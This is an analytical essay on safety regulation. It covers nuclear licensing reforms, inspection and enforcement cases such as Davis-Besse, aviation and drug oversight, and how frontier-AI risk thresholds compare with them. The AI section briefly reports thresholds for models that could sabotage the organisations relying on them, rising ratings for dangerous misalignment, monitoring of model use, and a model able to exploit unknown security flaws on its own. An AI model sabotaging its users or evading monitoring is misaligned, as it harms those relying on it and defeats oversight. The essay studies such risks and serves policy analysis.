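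Economists call the delay in approving new medicines "drug lag." After Congress began requiring proof in 1962 that drugs work, the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year fell by more than half, and Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that patients had lost more from the delay than they gained from the extra evidence. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug already on sale in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then found that it could damage the eyes and scar the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Delay also kept thalidomide off the American market. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for more data until evidence of birth defects emerged in Europe, and the agency did not approve the drug until 1998, when it did so for a complication of leprosy.

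Those two cases do not settle how to balance safety against delay, because heart drugs that proved safe also arrived late. But a regulator can often work faster without requiring less evidence. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and typical review times fell from more than two years to about one. The fees came with review deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data. If the finding is right, a deadline can lead reviewers to approve drugs they would otherwise have questioned.

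### The American push for faster nuclear licensing

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the agency must propose rules within nine months and issue final rules within 18 months, by 23 November 2026. The order also gives the NRC 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor. The law firm Pillsbury points out that Congress had set a limit of 25 months in the ADVANCE Act of 2024.

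Several of the changes concern hearings. American law requires a hearing on every construction permit, even if nobody objects. In April 2026 the NRC removed the requirements for these hearings that its own rules had imposed beyond the statute. In November it shortened the deadlines for hearings that opponents request. The law firm Morgan Lewis, on its blog *Up & Atom*, expects quicker and more predictable cases, but says that everyone involved will have to do more work at the start. This early work is likely to be harder for a citizens' group that has just read the application than for a company that has spent years preparing it.

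Another rule, in force since 25 November, lets a company rely on an earlier approval by the Department of Energy or the Department of War if either has authorised and tested a demonstration reactor of the same design. gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) calls it the first major change to the reactor regulations finalised under the order. The order called for the NRC to look only at risks that are new in commercial use. Under the final text, an applicant must explain how the earlier approval satisfies each NRC requirement it is meant to cover, and how it has dealt with any change in the design, the site or the safety assumptions. These conditions matter because changes made after an earlier approval can be dangerous, as they were in the 737 MAX, whose reviewers also started from an older approval.

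The reactor licensing package that the NRC proposed in July 2026 would also change the order of the stages. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), a company could start building the parts of a plant that do not affect safety once the NRC had accepted its application for review, but safety-related parts would still have to wait for approval. The NRC would also stop supervising some suppliers directly, and it would allow reactors in more populated areas if an assessment of social risks and benefits justified the site.

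Building early saves time, and the company bears the loss if the NRC refuses approval. But a hold point is meant partly to keep the regulator from having to decide on a half-built plant, and early building weakens that protection. The pressure to approve should be modest if companies build only offices and cooling towers, and greater if they define "safety" narrowly so that they can build more before approval. A related proposal would shrink environmental reviews. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that applicants could write the environmental documents themselves, within page limits.

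Some of the acceleration came before these rules. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that supports advanced reactors, reports that the NRC finished its review of TerraPower's construction permit in 18 months instead of the scheduled 27. Two other permit reviews were on course to take 17 and 18.5 months. The Alliance credits disciplined project management and clear communication. This weakens the argument that the NRC can meet the new deadline only by asking applicants for less, though a construction permit is only the first step of the old two-step process.

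### Part 57: a short review for small reactors

The biggest change to the stages themselves is Part 57, which the NRC proposed in May 2026 for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. To qualify, a designer would have to show that even a severe accident, chosen as an upper bound on the consequences, would give a person outside the site a radiation dose of no more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts). This is about four times what the average person in Britain receives in a year from all sources. The reactor could also contain no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium.

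A company could apply for the construction permit and the operating licence together if its design was final. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) outlines a process with a single safety review, at most one hearing, and an operating licence 6 to 12 months after the agency accepts the application. The NRC rejected the combined licence as a model because the tests before fuel loading, and the hearing that can follow them, might take too long. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would focus on new or unusual design features.

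The NRC expects savings of $3.76 billion if it discounts future savings at 7 percent a year, or $11.84 billion at 3 percent. The estimates differ this much because most of the savings lie far in the future. The savings also depend on companies building many of these reactors. In October 2026, a month before the order's deadline, the NRC still described Part 57 as a proposal.

Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* supports matching the review to the possible harm, as the NRC has long done for university research reactors. But it doubts the fuel limit, which would admit a reactor such as NuScale's module and exclude TerraPower's Natrium, regardless of the dose an accident at either might cause. It also says that, because the proposal allows remote and partly autonomous control, the NRC has to explain who would notice a problem, and how, if no inspector is permanently on site.

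The dose limit relies heavily on one calculation. If the designer has overlooked a type of accident, the reactor wrongly enters the short process and avoids the detailed review most likely to find the error. Physical limits help because a reactor with little fuel can release only a limited amount of radioactive material. They justify a lighter review better than a low estimated probability would.

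### The AI Now Institute's criticism

AI companies are among those who want reactors quickly, to power their data centres. In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, the safety engineers Guerra and Khlaaf argue that this demand is undermining nuclear regulation. AI companies have spoken of needing between 5 and 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028, but one large reactor supplies about one gigawatt, and developing a plant often takes 10 to 20 years. Guerra and Khlaaf think that no safe process can deliver that much power in time, so the demand puts pressure on the safety rules. They also say that AI companies now invest in the reactor firms that will supply them, which gives them an interest in how strictly those firms treat safety.

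American rules have long required operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a requirement similar to Britain's ALARP, on the assumption that any dose carries some risk. Guerra and Khlaaf object that officials are weakening radiation protection by discarding such principles without evidence for a replacement. In July 2026 the NRC proposed deleting the phrase, though Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) notes that the exposure limits would stay the same. The change could still matter. Workers may legally receive 50 millisieverts a year, but most receive a small fraction of that, partly because their employers have had to keep looking for ways to reduce doses.

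Guerra and Khlaaf also oppose the use of language models to write licensing documents, which Microsoft and others promote as a way to save time. Engineers write a safety case partly to think through how the plant could fail, and they may skip that thinking if a model produces the text. Small errors could also have serious consequences, and a model with access to sensitive nuclear data could leak it. These are good reasons to control how companies use the tools. Guerra and Khlaaf also call the promised savings impossible, which is harder to defend now that models are much more capable than when their report appeared. An engineer can use a model to search old applications or check a document for contradictions and still do the reasoning.

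Their broadest criticism is that the executive order makes the NRC less independent of the president, and so more likely to accept risks for political reasons. In *Nuclear power's new rule book*, Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026) answer such arguments by saying that independence is only one of several safeguards. The Environmental Protection Agency has always answered to the president and has saved many lives, while some independent agencies have failed to protect the public. They are just as critical of those who cite the good record of existing reactors, because the technology and rules behind that record are changing. They add that the ADVANCE Act requires the NRC to license reactors efficiently, and that judges, not the agency, have had the final say on what "efficient" means since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling. They expect courts to require a comparison of costs and benefits, which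 could make it harder for the NRC to justify extra safety margins whose value it cannot calculate.

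## Inspection and enforcement once a system is in use

A reactor that met every requirement when it opened may fail some of them ten years later. Pumps wear out, experienced staff retire, and owners alter the plant to get more power. Regulators therefore keep checking reactors for as long as their licences last, using their own inspectors and the reports that operators must send them.

### Inspectors on site and reports from operators

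The NRC stations at least two of its own resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. They work there full time, watch the control room and can enter almost any area without an escort. The NRC has traditionally reassigned them after seven years at most, to keep them from growing too close to the people they inspect. Specialists from regional offices visit to examine subjects such as engineering and emergency planning.

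Before recent cuts, routine inspection of a typical two-reactor nuclear plant took 2,012 hours a year, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). That is about one person's working year for a site with hundreds of employees and thousands of safety-related parts. Inspectors can check only a sample, so they use risk assessments to pick the equipment whose failure would matter most.

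Operators also have to report many problems themselves. Under the NRC's long-standing rules, a plant must notify the agency within one hour of declaring an emergency, within four hours of most unplanned automatic shutdowns, and within eight hours of finding a main safety barrier seriously degraded. A written report on the causes follows within 60 days. American drug companies have 15 days to report a serious side effect that the label does not mention. These duties work well for events that are hard to hide, such as a reactor shutdown, but less well for a mistake that only the person who made it knows about.

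### Confidential reports of near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

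The FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove the names and alert the FAA and the industry to hazards. The FAA will not fine or suspend someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. This promise does not cover crimes, accidents, or people the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

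These reports are voluntary, so they cannot be used to calculate how often a mistake happens. Someone also has to act on the warnings. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators then searched existing records and found 85 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft near the airport had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Despite these close calls, the FAA had not moved the helicopter route.

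### Approving changes

Most regulators sort modifications by how much harm they could do. The FDA must approve a major change in how a company makes a drug before the company sells the new version, but minor changes need only appear in an annual report. The operator of an American reactor must ask the NRC before making a change that would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident, or make a new type of accident possible. The operator itself decides whether a change meets these criteria, and inspectors check a sample of its decisions.

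Southern California Edison relied on this rule when it replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant around 2010. These large heat exchangers contain thousands of tubes, and in the new design some tubes vibrated and rubbed against each other. One leaked in January 2012, less than a year after its generator entered service, and Edison closed the plant permanently in 2013. Nobody was hurt, but the case shows a weakness in the rule, because an operator that misunderstands a change is also likely to misjudge whether the change needs a review.

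In 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) abolished its separate inspection procedure for plant modifications and divided the work among other inspections. Staff wanted a new yearly engineering inspection to look at important modifications sooner. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the commissioners decided to hold it only every three years because other inspections can sample engineering work when needed.

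### How the NRC grades a fault

Until 2000, senior managers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) met to decide which nuclear plants belonged on a "Watch List" of poor performers. A listed plant usually shut down for a year or two to fix its problems, at a cost of perhaps $250 million to $500 million. NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Basis Document* (2024) recounts complaints that the decisions were subjective and that regional offices treated similar plants differently. The Reactor Oversight Process replaced the list with numerical thresholds.

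When an operator's poor work has left equipment degraded, NRC analysts estimate how much this raised the yearly probability of core damage. The *Significance Determination Process* (2026) assigns each result one of four colours, and a separate manual sets the response to each colour.

| Colour | Added yearly probability of core damage | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in a million | The operator corrects the fault, and normal inspections continue |
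| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | NRC inspectors review the operator's analysis of the cause |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | The NRC also checks for itself how far the problem extends |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | A much broader inspection, an outside assessment of the plant's safety culture, a meeting with the commissioners and written commitments to improve |

Two Yellow findings lead to the same response as one Red. After a Red finding, the NRC may order a shutdown but does not have to. It must order one if it concludes that it can no longer trust the operator to protect the public, but no colour automatically leads to that conclusion. The NRC uses other criteria to assign colours in areas such as security and emergency planning, where analysts cannot calculate a core damage frequency.

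The calculation subtracts the plant's normal core damage frequency from its frequency with the fault, then multiplies the difference by the fraction of a year that the fault lasted. Suppose that a plant's normal frequency is 2 in 100,000 a year and that losing an emergency pump raises it to 12 in 100,000. The difference is 1 in 10,000. If the pump was out of order for 73 days, a fifth of a year, the added risk is

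0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000,

which is Yellow. If the operator had found the fault after 18 days, it would have been White, and after three days Green. Operators therefore have a reason to test equipment often.

The NRC set the thresholds a factor of ten apart partly to allow for errors in the estimates, but that margin can be too small. In the earlier example of two backup generators, the assumption about shared causes changed the estimate elevenfold, enough to move a finding from one colour to the next. Grading can also be slow, as the NRC allows itself 255 days to decide the colour, though the operator has to correct the fault in any case.

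A more serious weakness concerns faults that overlap. Under NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021), analysts grade each finding as if everything else at the plant were in its normal state. Suppose that two unrelated maintenance mistakes disable both generators in the earlier example for the same tenth of a year. With only one generator disabled, the added risk is about

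0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000,

so each mistake counts as White. With both disabled, every loss of grid power leads to core damage, and the added risk is

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

That is ten times the threshold for Red. The 2021 document justified grading findings separately on the grounds that the Action Matrix, the NRC's table of responses, would add them up. In January 2026 the commissioners ended that for White findings. Under NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), several White findings no longer trigger the response for a Yellow. The change makes sense when faults happen at different times, since four White findings of 2 in a million each total less risk than one Yellow. When faults overlap, it removes the safeguard the NRC had relied on. Managers can still depart from the matrix if the result seems wrong. One commissioner voted against the change, according to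 a vote sheet published by the NRC.

The same decision stopped counting White findings that operators identify themselves, although inspectors still follow them up. The aim resembles that of aviation's confidential reports, which is to leave people better off reporting a problem than staying silent about it.

Most plants have stayed in or near the best of the matrix's five columns, which run from normal inspection to shutdown. Beyond Nuclear (2024), an anti-nuclear group, published a tally showing an average position of 1.22 for all reactors from late 2000 to 2023. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) counted ten reactors that spent the whole first decade in the best column. These results could mean that the plants were safe or that inspectors missed problems, and inspectors did miss a very large problem in at least one case.

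### Davis-Besse

The reactor at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio sits in a steel vessel with a removable lid, called the head. The control rods pass through the head inside metal tubes called nozzles. The cooling water contains boric acid, which can corrode ordinary steel if it leaks out and dries. The industry considered this danger in 1993 and concluded that operators would notice a leak long before the head corroded badly. The NRC agreed, according to its brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*.

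There were signs of a leak for years. From 1999, rust particles clogged the filters of the plant's radiation monitors so fast that workers replaced them every few days instead of monthly. Boric acid coated the cooling equipment inside the containment building. In 2000 workers photographed rust-coloured deposits on the head. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, found that NRC inspectors knew of signs of leakage and corrosion but did not recognise their importance or fully pass the information on. NRC managers regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, and it was in the best column of the matrix.

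In early 2001 inspectors at another plant found cracks running around its nozzles. A nozzle cracked in this way can break off and leave a hole in the reactor. The NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year, which would have required Davis-Besse to shut down early. CBS News reported that 14 plants were due for inspection. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant refuelled in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002.

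The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made this decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. It also found that the staff had, in effect, demanded absolute proof of danger before they would act, which reversed the usual burden of proof. The NRC's chairman disputed these findings, and the NRC (2004) told the GAO that the GAO's draft report was not balanced. An account published by NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, accused the agency of knowingly violating its own safety policies. NRC staff did not know about the corrosion when they agreed to the delay, and FirstEnergy had misled them about how thoroughly it had inspected the head. But they knew that nobody could rule out dangerous cracks.

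On 5 March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a cavity in the reactor vessel head by chance. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, it covered 20 to 30 square inches and went through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed to hold the pressure, kept the cooling water in. If the lining had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency pumps. The NRC graded the finding Red and later estimated the added probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, 60 times the Red threshold.

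The plant stayed closed for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $600 million in repairs and replacement electricity. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest ever. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Courts convicted two former employees, who received probation. The closure cost the company about 18 times as much as the two penalties combined, so the fear of a long shutdown was probably a much stronger deterrent than the fines.

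An NRC task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. In 2003 the agency ordered regular inspections of the heads on all reactors of this general type. Extra attention to FirstEnergy's safety culture continued until 2009.

### From a warning to the loss of a licence

The NRC deals with most small violations by recording them and checking that the operator has corrected them. For more serious violations, it issues a formal notice that the operator must answer in writing, and it can fine the operator more than $350,000 a day for each violation. It can also order specific changes, or suspend or revoke the licence. The Justice Department prosecutes criminal violations.

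*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives the best-known argument for climbing this ladder one step at a time. Most companies will comply if a regulator explains the problem, and persuasion is cheap. Punishing them immediately wastes money and teaches them to hide information and fight every point in court. The regulator should therefore begin with persuasion, escalate if the company does not cooperate, and ease off when it does. This requires severe sanctions at the top of the ladder to make early warnings credible. It also requires milder ones in between, because if the regulator's only sanction is to close a plant that supplies a million homes, companies will guess that it won't do so.

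Robert Baldwin and Julia Black object in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that gradual escalation may be unsuitable where the risk is catastrophic. A regulator learns whether persuasion has worked by waiting for the next violation, which may be the disaster itself. In March 1987 the NRC skipped the lower steps and shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. It imposed a $1.25 million fine the following year.

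Aviation regulators can address a fault in a whole fleet through an airworthiness directive, an order that owners must obey before they can legally fly the aircraft. In October 2025 an Airbus A320 suddenly lost height, injuring several people. Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent version of its software. In November European and American regulators ordered airlines to fix the affected aircraft before their next passenger flights. About 6,000 aircraft needed the repair, and for most of them mechanics only had to restore the previous software, which took a few hours.

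A grounding is a directive that airlines have no quick way to comply with. After the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the flight-control software malfunctioned. Its analysts then estimated that without a repair the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA's standard is that not even one catastrophic failure should be expected, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash happened on 10 March 2019. China grounded the MAX the next day and the FAA did so on 13 March. The American ban lasted 20 months.

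Regulators rarely withdraw an approval permanently, and doing so can take years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on condition that a further trial confirm the benefit. The trial failed to confirm it in 2019, but the company contested the withdrawal, and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023.

### The accident record and its causes

Flying has become far safer. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, with 244 deaths on board. Yearly death totals vary a lot. A single Air India crash in June 2025 killed 260 people.

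Nuclear power has caused few deaths for the electricity it produces. Our World in Data, a research site at Oxford, estimates about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, against about 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution. No power reactor has melted down since 2011, a period in which the world's reactors have run for at least 5,500 reactor-years. By the formula for tests without a failure, that is enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the meltdown rate is below about 1 in 1,800 per reactor-year, but too short a record to confirm that reactors meet the benchmark of 1 in 10,000.

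NRC staff report that the number of events that could have led to core damage at American nuclear plants has fallen by about 60 percent since 2000, and that automatic and emergency shutdowns have roughly halved, despite a slight rise in recent years. They credit plant modifications, better maintenance, extra equipment and fewer parts whose failure alone would cause trouble. One commissioner, in a vote published by the NRC, also credits the portable pumps and generators that plants bought after Fukushima.

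Engineering and regulation are hard to separate here, because the NRC ordered plants to prepare that portable equipment. Aviation has similar cases. Engineers led by Don Bateman invented a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and some airlines bought it voluntarily. After the 1974 crash near Dulles, the FAA required it on all large airliners. The FAA shares credit with the engineers because its rule put the device in the aircraft of airlines that would not have paid for it.

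Companies have their own reasons to avoid accidents, since an idle reactor earns nothing. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety improved at American reactors after regulated utilities sold them to companies that depended on market prices. Both groups had the same safety regulator, so regulation cannot explain the difference. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after Three Mile Island, inspects plants and grades them confidentially, and the grades affect the plants' insurance premiums. Members take the institute seriously because an accident at one plant could close all the others.

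Liability probably contributes less. American law caps what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident at about $16 billion. Japan's government has estimated the cost of Fukushima at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. A plant's owner therefore does not bear the full cost of the worst accidents, which is one reason to regulate the plant.

The best evidence that inspections themselves prevent harm comes from ordinary workplaces. California chose some sites for safety inspections at random, and David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared them with similar uninspected sites. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected sites, with no sign of lost jobs. Researchers cannot run such an experiment on nuclear meltdowns, but differences in airline safety between countries are suggestive. Barnett and Reig Torra found that the death rate per boarding was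 about 36 times higher in the most dangerous group of countries than in the safest. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same aircraft, so much of the gap must come from training, maintenance, airports and oversight, all of which also depend on national wealth.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted in March 2026 to cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent, although nobody has reliably measured how much inspection contributed to the industry's improved performance. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) cites that improvement as a reason for the cut. Inspection hours had barely changed since 2000, so it is unclear from this trend what would have happened with fewer. The effects of the cut will also be hard to see at first, because fewer inspections produce fewer findings whether or not plants are safer. Findings fell to their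 lowest point in 2020, when the pandemic kept inspectors away. The commissioners asked for a review of the new engineering inspections after two years. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of all its reforms on safety.

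## What level of risk from frontier AI would be acceptable

No government has published a numerical limit on the risk from frontier AI comparable to the NRC's safety goals for reactors. Laws and company policies mostly set their limits in terms of things that are easier to measure, such as the computation used to train a model or its dangerous capabilities. Whether those limits keep the risk acceptable depends on how well these measures predict harm and how much harm people should have to tolerate.

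### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which rules apply. The EU AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets one at 10²⁶. A developer can work out where a model will fall before training starts. Suppose it plans to run 20,000 chips for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), and each chip completes 400 trillion useful operations a second:

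20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The model would pass the European threshold but not the Californian one.

Computation is a poor guide to danger, though. A model that generates video may need more computation than one that can help design a virus. Better training methods also let developers get the same results with less computation. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model in two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far below the Californian threshold.

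A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a science graduate make a biological weapon, at which a model needs added safeguards. Testers need at least an intermediate copy of the model to check whether it has reached that level. Ability is more closely tied to harm than computation is, but the harm also depends on how many people want such a weapon, whether they can get past the model's safeguards, and how well society can respond to an attack. A risk threshold accounts for these factors because it limits the likelihood of the harm itself.

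| Threshold | What it measures | When a developer can check it | How well it tracks harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations performed in training | Before training, from the plan | Poorly |
| Capability | What the model can do | Once there is a model to test | Better, but it leaves out attackers, safeguards and society's defences |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | At any time, but only as an estimate | Directly, if the estimate is right |

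### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 that compute thresholds should identify models that need closer scrutiny, while capability thresholds should trigger most of the safeguards. Risk thresholds, combined with a model of how a capability could lead to harm, should help determine where to set the capability thresholds.

A simplified example shows how this could work. Suppose a government will accept an AI model that adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Analysts think that two groups a year would attempt such an attack, and that unrestricted help from the model would raise each group's chance of success by one percentage point. Without safeguards, the added risk is about

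2 × 0.01 = 0.02 per year, or 1 in 50.

To meet the limit, safeguards would have to stop all but one in 200 attempts to get this help. A weaker model that raised each group's chance by only 0.005 percentage points would meet the limit without safeguards, so the capability threshold should be set at that level. If 20 groups would try rather than two, safeguards would have to stop all but one in 2,000 attempts. Analysts have very little evidence about how many groups would try.

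Koessler and colleagues still think risk thresholds are worth setting. A threshold makes a company compare dangers in the same unit, so that it does not spend heavily on a small risk of cyberattack while neglecting a larger biological one. It also fixes the limit before the company has measured a risk and has more reason to argue that it is acceptable. Like other rules about outcomes, a threshold leaves the company free to find better safeguards.

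Koessler and colleagues object to relying on risk thresholds mainly because nobody can estimate the risk reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well why models fail. Estimates also require combining what companies know about their models' capabilities with government intelligence about who might misuse them. A strict limit also gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate experts to estimate each step of an attack, so that no single person controls the result, and they expect regulators to need their own estimates.

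They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. For example, an estimate above the limit could require a company to notify its board or the regulator, or to run more tests, rather than automatically block a release. This is a reasonable response to bad estimates, but it also lets a company dismiss an estimate as unreliable whenever it is inconvenient. One purpose of the threshold was to prevent that kind of reasoning.

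Since 2024, capability thresholds have spread from three companies to about twelve, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on them. The thresholds have also become harder to check. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its new model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Koessler and colleagues had preferred capability thresholds because the tests gave much more certain results than risk estimates did. That advantage has shrunk, although risk estimates are still not dependable.

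### What the companies' frameworks limit

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its capability thresholds mostly in words. One covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that could sabotage the organisations that rely on them. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely, or that their models will not carry out such sabotage. The policy does not define a significant increase. The threshold for automated AI research is numerical, but it measures the speed of progress. A developer crosses it if AI progresses as much in one year as it otherwise would have in two, and automation is a plausible cause.

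OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to such harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open new ones. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability requires them during development too. But OpenAI does not say what probability of such harm would be too high.

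In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the upper level, Critical, because with suitable tools Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework and had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 percent.

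Google DeepMind comes closest to describing its thresholds in terms of risk. Several of the "critical capability levels" in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework refer to additional expected harm at severe scale, for instance from cyberattacks. But the framework does not specify how much expected harm would be unacceptable.

None of the three companies states a maximum probability of catastrophe. Anthropic does publish an overall judgement of risk every few months, also in words. In August 2026 it raised its rating for dangerous misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings) from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers cannot tell whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold, or whether "low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Such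 ratings are also hard to check, because the evidence needed to support one depends on the probability it stands for. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that it did not adequately support a "very low" rating for the risk from automated research.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. But Williams and Freund found a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

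The version that took effect on 24 February removed the promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model is now only a recommendation. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Williams and Freund report a second reason, which is that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger enormous costs under the old policy, giving the company an incentive not to do so.

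The February text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match them. Neither commitment applies when several companies are similarly advanced and some are careless, which is when a race would be most dangerous. Anthropic clarified in April that it may pause in any circumstances, but it did not commit to doing so.

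Williams and Freund disliked the change at first because a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted governments to act. They came to think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would probably break. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, though Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

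*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expects from future models. Under the company's new policy, meeting the threshold leads to more security research, fuller logging of its own AI development, and a published risk report reviewed by at least one outside party. These measures could catch problems, but development continues in the meantime, so the threshold is not a hold point.

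The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, a company will rewrite the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger that the thresholds miss, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release. If he is right, the written thresholds matter less than the judgement of the people applying them. Nuclear power operators, by contrast, cannot change their own limits or justify a breach by pointing to a rival's poor safety record. Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers.

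### Absolute and marginal risk

The dispute over pausing is partly about which risk to measure. Absolute risk is the total chance of harm from AI systems. Marginal risk is how much one company's model adds to the risk that would exist without it. Suppose five companies offer similar models, and criminals' access to them raises the yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack by one percentage point. If one company withdraws its model, the criminals switch to another, and the chance barely falls. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero, although together they have raised the chance by one percentage point.

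Marginal risk is still the right measure for some decisions. If withdrawing a model would prevent no attacks, it would remove the model's benefits without making anyone safer. Koessler and colleagues also prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, as long as the increase is given in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. But they warn that if companies may include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each could behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

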